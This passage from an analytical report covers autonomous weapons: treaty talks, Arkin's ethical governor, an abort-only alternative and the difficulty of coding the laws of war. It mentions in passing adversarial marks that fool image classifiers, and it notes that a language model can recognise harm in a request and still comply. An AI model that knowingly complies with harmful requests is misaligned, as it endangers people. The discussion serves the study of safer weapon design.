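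The philosopher Linda Eggert considers the victims' rights. On the usual view, violating someone's right means breaching a duty to them. Machines have no duties, so it isn't clear that a machine can violate a patient's right not to be killed. Treating the death as bad luck seems wrong to her, because patients who had done nothing to lose their rights would have no more claim to redress than the victims of a storm. If something without duties could violate rights, then a falling boulder could violate them too. Designers could instead program the weapon to act as if it knew that civilians had rights, much as Wallach and Allen's remark about metaphor would allow. Eggert objects that obeying a duty involves knowing that one is under it and seeing which alternatives it rules out.

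She considers the simplest reply, that the designers and commanders breached their duties. This works whenever the harm can be traced to careless design or a careless launch. It doesn't work where everyone took proper care, but then it is less obvious that anybody violated the patients' rights. The dead may still be owed more than people killed by lightning, since an army deliberately imposed the risk for its own purposes. A duty to compensate their families needn't depend on finding that someone had a guilty mind.

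### Where the rules stand in December 2026

No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main talks are under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a new rule. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding.

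Under the GGE on LAWS draft text of December 2025, states may not use these weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. Additional Protocol I already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker can't limit. The draft adds the word "anticipated", which makes foresight an explicit condition. It also specifies that the effects should be "adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use". States should ensure this partly by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. For the drone over the town, a limit on duration might have ended the search after ten minutes, before the children left school.

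ICRC (2026), a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, supported keeping this ban, which was also in the July 2026 draft. It also supported keeping requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Some states disliked those words. In a United Nations transcript, one delegate points out that they have separate technical meanings and proposes that a system need only be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. That test is sensible if states apply it honestly, because a commander needs to know how often a drone fails to detect children more than how its network works.

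The draft's requirement that a weapon's effects be understood has become weaker. In December 2025, the draft asked states to ensure that a weapon's "anticipated effects in different circumstances, are understood". On 3 September 2026, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that an understanding "is difficult to ensure". The revised text would replace "are understood" with "can be understood", so a state could comply by providing a manual even if nobody read it.

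The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript from the following week, Austria complains that a few delegations forced late changes and that important paragraphs were gone. Russia sees no convincing case for additional restrictions. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye says that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards. It also doesn't want the text to become the basis of a binding treaty.

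Most governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on them in 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and a second in 2024 by 166 to 3. The second only arranged consultations, because the United States and a few others opposed a mandate for treaty negotiations. On 29 October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's First Committee that called for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States had instead proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding document.

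Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations on new rules, but the convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November, agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. The experts may recommend whether the accord should be binding, so a treaty remains possible, as the UN's disarmament chief stresses in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the outcome and again called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people. The United States and Russia both voted in October against negotiations, and either could block a treaty in 2028 because the decision requires consensus.

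US Directive 3000.09 covers systems that, as quoted in Sari (2026), "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" once activated. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing must show that the weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". This is stricter than testing without an adversary, because it includes enemy deception such as faking a video feed or painting a red cross on a headquarters. Senior officials must also approve many of these weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive that approval in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review. The directive is a defence department policy, and the department can change it without asking other states.

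## Building a weapon that holds fire because of predicted harm

The "guilt" variable that Sharkey compared to a thermostat is part of a larger design that Ronald Arkin developed with US Army funding. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) calls the design's central component an ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine running within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. If the software proposes an unlawful attack, the governor substitutes an acceptable action or makes the weapon do nothing.

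### How the governor works

The governor runs through these checks each time the weapon proposes to fire:

1. It assembles evidence. It turns data from the sensors, the mission plan and outside intelligence into statements such as "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It checks whether the weapon has identified the target with enough certainty. If not, the weapon can try to get a better look.
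3. It checks the prohibitions, which programmers have coded from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, a force's own orders about when it may fight. If even one applies, the weapon may not fire. If it applies because a known target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.
4. It checks the obligations, which come from the rules of engagement. At least one has to apply, for example "enemy convoys must be engaged".
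5. It estimates the collateral damage from different munitions, targeting patterns and release points, and looks for a combination that would probably destroy the target with little harm to civilians. If no combination is acceptable, the weapon holds fire.

Whenever the governor blocks an attack, it reports the reason to the human commander.

Because of the fourth check, a weapon with no obligations on its list never fires, even at a lawful target. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that permission alone is inadequate. An explicit obligation makes it easier to establish who is responsible for an attack, because somebody had to write the obligation and somebody had to accept it.

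Whether the weapon is cognisant of harm in Wallach and Allen's sense depends mainly on the fifth check, the only one that forecasts harm to people. The prohibitions mostly concern things that are already present, such as a hospital next to the target.

Missing evidence can stop the weapon from firing at one stage and allow it to fire at another. If the camera can't identify the target, the second check fails and the weapon holds fire. But a prohibition applies only if the evidence shows that its condition is met. If the sensors miss a clinic and nobody entered it in the mission data, the governor has no statement about a medical facility, and the weapon may fire. A safer rule would allow firing only with evidence that a search of the area found no clinic. Even this rule would fail if the search used the detector from the hospital example, which misses clinics in converted schools.

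### What the simulations showed

Arkin's team tested the governor in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. One test recreated an event reported in 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. A simulated drone finds enemy fighters in a cemetery, inside a zone where its orders let it attack. Its controller proposes to attack, as it does for every enemy it identifies in these tests. The governor then evaluates this prohibition:

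TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

The designers had classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so both parts are true. The governor blocks the attack and shows the commander which rule stopped it.

In another test, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would have damaged the hospital, and kept searching until it found one that spared both buildings. A bomb released there could still kill the people in the taxi, but the governor allowed the attack because its designers had given the convoy enough military importance to permit limited harm to civilians.

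*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), Arkin's final report to the Army, describes all the parts of the system as prototypes in the same simulator. The tests are good evidence that the software applies its rules as the programmers wrote them, but they provide no evidence that a drone could recognise a funeral, since none of the tests required a real camera to detect one. The figures for the weapons were also hypothetical.

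### Two munitions and a ceiling

An invented example shows how much the fifth check depends on a number that people supply. A drone has found a rocket launcher and carries two kinds of munition:

| | Chance of destroying the launcher | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Munition A | 0.8 | 3 |
| Munition B | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Suppose the governor picks the most effective munition whose expected deaths don't exceed a ceiling. With a ceiling of 3 deaths it picks A, and with a ceiling of 1 it picks B. With a ceiling of 0.2 both munitions exceed the limit, so the weapon holds fire. The forecasts are the same in all three cases. People set the ceiling, which determines what counts as excessive, so the governor solves only the easy proportionality problem.

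This weapon would pass the intervention test. With the ceiling at 1, if an engineer changed B's forecast from 0.5 to 1.5, the weapon would hold fire. Predicted harm therefore controls the choice, and in the right direction. But the forecast could still be wrong. If the drone's camera detects only one in three of the civilians nearby, B's true figure is 1.5, but the weapon will fire because its forecast is still 0.5.

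Someone also has to decide whether the ceiling applies to each shot or to the whole attack. Munition B fails 40% of the time. If every shot carries the same risk and the drone keeps firing B until it destroys the launcher, it will fire about 1.7 times on average (1/0.6), and the expected deaths will total 0.83. A ceiling of 0.6 per shot would permit every shot, even though the total exceeds 0.6.

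The governor can also choose badly when the ceiling is high, because it compares only single shots. Firing B, and firing it once more if the first shot misses, has an 84% chance (1 − 0.4²) of destroying the launcher and causes 0.7 expected deaths (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5). This plan is more likely to destroy the launcher than A and would kill far fewer people on average, but a governor with a ceiling of 3 would choose A.

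In Arkin's prototype, the ceiling on collateral damage depends on the target's importance, rated from 1 to 5. The governor permits no collateral damage at 1 and a high level at 5. An officer who rates the launcher 5 instead of 2 therefore allows many more deaths, although a strike would be just as dangerous to the people living beside it.

### What happens after a mistake

Arkin's "ethical adaptor" restricts the weapon after it has done unexpected harm. The weapon estimates the damage before it fires and assesses it again afterwards, using its own sensors and reports from people on the ground. Its guilt goes up if:

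actual damage − predicted damage > a set margin

The increase in guilt is a(β − θ), where β is a weighted sum of casualties and damage, θ is a threshold set for each robot, and a is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the mission gets more important. As guilt accumulates, the adaptor disables the most destructive weapons first. At maximum guilt it disables all of them, and the robot can only do jobs such as reconnaissance until people have reviewed what happened.

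In Arkin and colleagues' example, a robotic helicopter drops a bomb after predicting no harm to civilians. Troops nearby then report two dead civilians, and the helicopter's sensors show a badly damaged building. Using weights the designers describe as arbitrary, the system adds 2 × 1 for the deaths, 1 × 50 for underestimating the casualties and 1 × 25 for underestimating the damage to buildings, for a total of 77. The multiplier *a* is 0.75 for a mission of medium importance, so, leaving θ aside, the guilt value rises by 57.75 on a scale where 100 disables every weapon.

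The two deaths contribute only 2 of the 77 points. If the helicopter had correctly predicted the deaths and the damage to the building, its guilt would have stayed the same unless an operator criticised the attack. So the variable mainly measures bad forecasts. Guilt is a strange name for this, and Arkin and colleagues say in a footnote that the robot doesn't feel guilt. McDermott might have renamed it "forecast error", which would also make its usefulness clearer, because a weapon that keeps forecasting badly shouldn't carry bombs.

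However, the adaptor can count only the harm that somebody finds, so it misses undiscovered bodies under rubble. It also responds less to harm on important missions, where a is small, and the limit on civilian harm is already higher for important targets. A commander who exaggerates the importance of an attack therefore weakens both safeguards.

### What the operator accepts

The last part of the design, the responsibility advisor, checks the operator's authorisation and the date of his training before a mission. The operator chooses from missions that a superior has already approved. He then reviews the obligations one at a time, along with news reports of similar cases, and reviews any prohibitions that have changed since his training. Finally, he types his name to accept responsibility.

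Arkin and colleagues had built only part of the advisor when they tested it. An experimenter posed as a new user, and the software showed the right rules for two missions, including the one in the cemetery. They left the question of whether such advice makes operators follow the law more closely to later experiments. The advisor doesn't require the operator to learn how often the weapon's forecasts miss civilians, which he needs to know to foresee what the weapon will do. Typing his name to accept responsibility is therefore only weak evidence that he understood the risk.

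The advisor also handles overrides. Two authorised people must each send a message to make the weapon fire when the governor forbids it, while one operator can stop it from firing. In both cases the software reverses the governor's answer:

| Governor | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Don't fire | Off | Can't fire |
| Don't fire | On | Can fire |
| Fire | Off | Can fire |
| Fire | On | Can't fire |

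This arrangement could be dangerous. Suppose the governor permits an attack, but the operator sees children and switches on the override, so the weapon can't fire. A second later the governor's evidence improves and it forbids the attack too. If the override is still on, the table now gives "can fire". The designers may have intended the software to cancel the override whenever the governor's answer changes, but a stop command that always means "can't fire" would be simpler and safer.

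Arkin and colleagues suggest that leaving out the override that permits firing may be wise, so that the weapon can err only by holding fire. Many people seem to want a weapon that can refuse orders. In Arkin's survey for the same project, 59% of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was a young American or Western European man who liked technology, so the figure may not represent the wider public.

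### A weapon that can only abort

The governor needs a great deal of information. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a much simpler design, which they call "minimally-just" AI. A person chooses the target and orders the strike as usual, but the weapon aborts if it unexpectedly detects a protected symbol (such as a red cross), a protected site, or a sign of surrender in the target area.

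| | Arkin's governor | Minimal design |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the particular target | The weapon, within its orders | A person |
| What the weapon must recognise | The target, the civilians around it, protected places and surrender | Protected symbols and sites, and surrender |
| Whether it must predict casualties | Yes, for each munition and release point | No |
| Whether it needs a rating of the target's importance | Yes | No |
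| What happens if the camera fails | It can't identify the target, so it holds fire | It detects nothing unexpected, so the strike goes ahead |

Galliott and Scholz argue that a governor that weighs conflicting interests is more complicated, so it has more ways to go wrong and could introduce a fatal error of its own. Their weapon can only cancel a strike that a person has already ordered. They think armies could build it with existing technology, and that reviewers of new weapons could make it a recommended standard.

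An enemy might exploit this design by painting a red cross on a headquarters. Galliott and Scholz answer that this is illegal, that the Red Cross could help to identify false markings, and that the weapon holds fire only for protected objects nobody expected. After a first strike aborts, an officer can investigate, conclude that the cross is false, and order another strike with the cross listed as expected, so the trick need not keep working. But an officer who wanted to destroy a real hospital could list its cross as expected too, so the design protects patients only from mistaken attacks.

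The enemy could also alter a real symbol so that the weapon doesn't recognise it. In one experiment that Galliott and Scholz discuss, researchers put marks like ordinary wear on a stop sign, and an image classifier took it for a 45-mph speed limit sign every time. Other researchers repeated the test with a detector, which first has to find the sign in the scene, and it recognised the sign every time. Galliott and Scholz infer that such tricks are much harder outside the laboratory, though they call for more research. The second result is reassuring only about those marks, because an attacker who knew that a weapon used a detector would design marks to defeat it.

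They also reply that a humanitarian site wouldn't destroy the weapon's seeker in self-defence, so once an enemy has done so, the weapon no longer needs to look for such a site. This doesn't follow if the gun that destroyed the seeker is beside a hospital or is defending the whole town.

The harder cases involve people with no protective symbol. Galliott and Scholz open with a list of incidents that AI might have prevented, including one in which a guided bomb hit a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing it. A weapon built to their specification would hit the train, because a passenger train carries no red cross, appears on no map of protected sites, and makes no sign of surrender. They could add trains to the list of things the weapon must not attack, and then buses, markets and families on foot, but the weapon would then have to recognise civilians in general, which is the problem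 they set out to avoid.

The minimal design hardly meets Wallach and Allen's requirement, because it represents a red cross in the impact area but need not represent an injured patient. In that respect it is closer to the care-home thermostat than to Winfield's robot. It could still start saving people sooner than the governor, since engineers would have far less to build. Its benefits would shrink if commanders ordered riskier strikes because they expected the weapon to abort the bad ones. A missile that aborts in flight could also harm people where it comes down.

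### Perception that nobody has built

Sharkey calls the governor a "back-end system", meaning that it relies entirely on information from other systems that nobody has developed yet. It cannot by itself distinguish between a baby and a wounded soldier, or between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank". The governor does draw simple logical conclusions from its evidence, so Sharkey goes too far when he says it has no inference engine. But it lacks the common sense to work out what the evidence should be.

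Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that their research assumes machines can discriminate targets accurately, which is "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They believe that machines will eventually outperform people because machines can have more sensors, process data faster and share what they detect from many positions.

Better sensors won't be enough, because part of the difficulty is legal. Sharkey points out that Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as someone who isn't a combatant, so programmers have no positive description to turn into code. A sharper camera can detect a man's rifle without showing whether he is guarding his sheep or fighting in a war.

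An army could avoid much of this problem by restricting the weapon to objects such as tanks and warships, which are easier to identify than fighters in ordinary clothes. The governor would then recognise its targets fairly reliably, but it would still need to find the civilians nearby, and restricting the targets doesn't make civilians easier to recognise.

Arkin also argued that such weapons need only behave better than human soldiers, who sometimes abuse civilians. That standard is reasonable if someone can measure how soldiers and machines behave in similar conditions. But 66% of the respondents to his survey wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and the simulations don't establish that robots would meet even the lower standard.

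### Turning law into code

Even if a weapon had perfect perception, programmers would still have to write the prohibitions. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024), by a philosopher at the US Military Academy, gives three reasons why following the law is harder than it looks.

The laws of war range from very specific to very general, and some forbid actions while others permit or require them. A specific rule such as "If the dishwasher is empty, rinse your dish and place it into the dishwasher" is easy to program because it names a condition and an action. A general rule such as "always treat people with respect" covers countless situations without naming any of them.

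The wording is also vague. Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. This rule could be very strict or require little, depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets. Schieman describes having the same trouble at home, where he tells his son not to hit people but can't state exactly when hitting someone would be justified.

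Finally, rules depend on one another. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing an enemy "treacherously". Lawyers usually read this as a ban on assassination, but only someone who knew the wider law would realise that. In Schieman's other example, the Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles marked with a red cross or red crescent. During counter-insurgency operations, the rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles, including some that seemed to be helping the wounded. A governor that checked for the symbol, found none, and moved on to the next rule would permit such an attack without taking into account why the law protects medical vehicles.

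The weapon may not need to interpret the law, because lawyers can do so beforehand and give it concrete tests. Arkin's prohibition for the cemetery works this way. Its written description forbids attacks on cultural property, but the coded version forbids attacks on any identified target near a cultural landmark, and somebody had to choose what "near" means. The coded rule is stricter than its description, so it errs towards holding fire, but an enemy who learned the distance could park launchers just inside it. Lawyers can also prepare only for the cases they think of, so the governor needs some way to recognise cases they didn't anticipate.

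Tomasz Zurek, Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers have worked on this translation in a model of a military device that follows humanitarian law. They divide the law on targeting into separate tests and list the variables each test needs. An engineer can use the list to see exactly what the sensors would have to measure, but it doesn't supply the measurements, so Sharkey's objection also applies to their device.

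Schieman considers another reply, that armies need weapons that act as the law requires, whether or not anything inside them represents the law. A machine might learn to do this from many examples of lawful attacks. He has some sympathy for this idea, since everyone might be better off with such machines than with human soldiers. But he objects that a machine trained on examples would learn, at best, something very close to the ban on targeting civilians. It might learn a ban with exceptions, and nobody could be sure what they were, because nobody can read the rule out of the trained network.

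An engineer could combine the two approaches by letting a trained network propose attacks and putting a coded governor after it. The ban on attacking civilians would then be explicit and have no exceptions. But the governor would still rely on another trained network to identify civilians. If that network never recognises civilians who carry tools that look like weapons, the governor would not apply the ban to them.

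A language model might help interpret words like "reasonable", because it was trained on text that uses them and can explain its interpretation. Testing it on questions about targeting law wouldn't be enough, because a model can recognise harm in a request and still comply, as the experiments on hidden states found. A better test would be to put the model in charge of a simulated weapon, change only the number of civilians near the target, and see whether the weapon held fire when the law required it to.

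### Whether the name does the work

Critics have called the idea of ethical weapons software an "ethical smoke-screen". They argue that a reassuring name makes people accept autonomous weapons before anyone has shown that they can spare civilians. Sharkey gives the example of the lawyers Anderson and Waxman, who opposed a ban and cited Arkin's research as an effort to capture distinction and proportionality in algorithms. Sharkey objects that Arkin was only suggesting that machines would one day solve these problems. A Pentagon advisory board gave the critics some support in 2012, when it warned that treating unmanned systems as if they could reason about morality "distracts from designing appropriate rules of engagement".

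Defenders can reply that a safety device can still be useful even if people misuse its reputation. A governor that prevented half the civilian deaths in each attack would save lives in that attack, whatever people called it. But if governments ordered twice as many attacks because they seemed cleaner, total civilian deaths would be the same as before. In Arkin's own survey, 69% of respondents thought that robots would make it easier to start wars.

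The political theorist Elke Schwarz objects to treating ethics as an engineering problem. On this view, a moral decision about killing requires a person who takes responsibility for it, and no procedure can replace that person. The objection is strong against a machine that sets its own limit on civilian deaths, but much weaker against a missile that turns away from a red cross, because a person has already ordered the strike and the missile can only call it off. The right-reasons argument also concerns the decision to kill, and isn't a reason to remove the abort mechanism.

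Better measurement would help both sides. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called ASIMOV that aims to develop ways to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to operate in it. Researchers could use a good benchmark to show that one governor fails to detect twice as many civilians as another, but they couldn't use it to decide how many deaths are acceptable in destroying a rocket launcher.

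### What such a weapon would need

Any weapon that is to hold fire because of predicted harm would need at least the following:

- Evidence that its sensors have searched the area for civilians, so that an empty record doesn't count as an empty street.
- Forecasts of civilian deaths for each munition and release point, which include people without protective symbols and cover repeated shots at the same target.
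- Error rates for those forecasts, measured in realistic places with an opponent trying to deceive the sensors, and given to the commander before launch.
- A ceiling on expected deaths that a named person sets for the particular kind of target and that the weapon can't raise.
- Coded rules that military lawyers have compared with the original law, and a way to stop when a case doesn't fit them.
- A default of holding fire whenever a sensor, a communications link or a rule fails.
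- A stop command that never turns into permission to fire, whatever the governor's answer.
- A check on the actual harm after each attack by someone who doesn't depend on the weapon's own sensors.
- A record of the evidence, forecasts and ceiling, detailed enough for an investigator to change the predicted harm and replay the decision.
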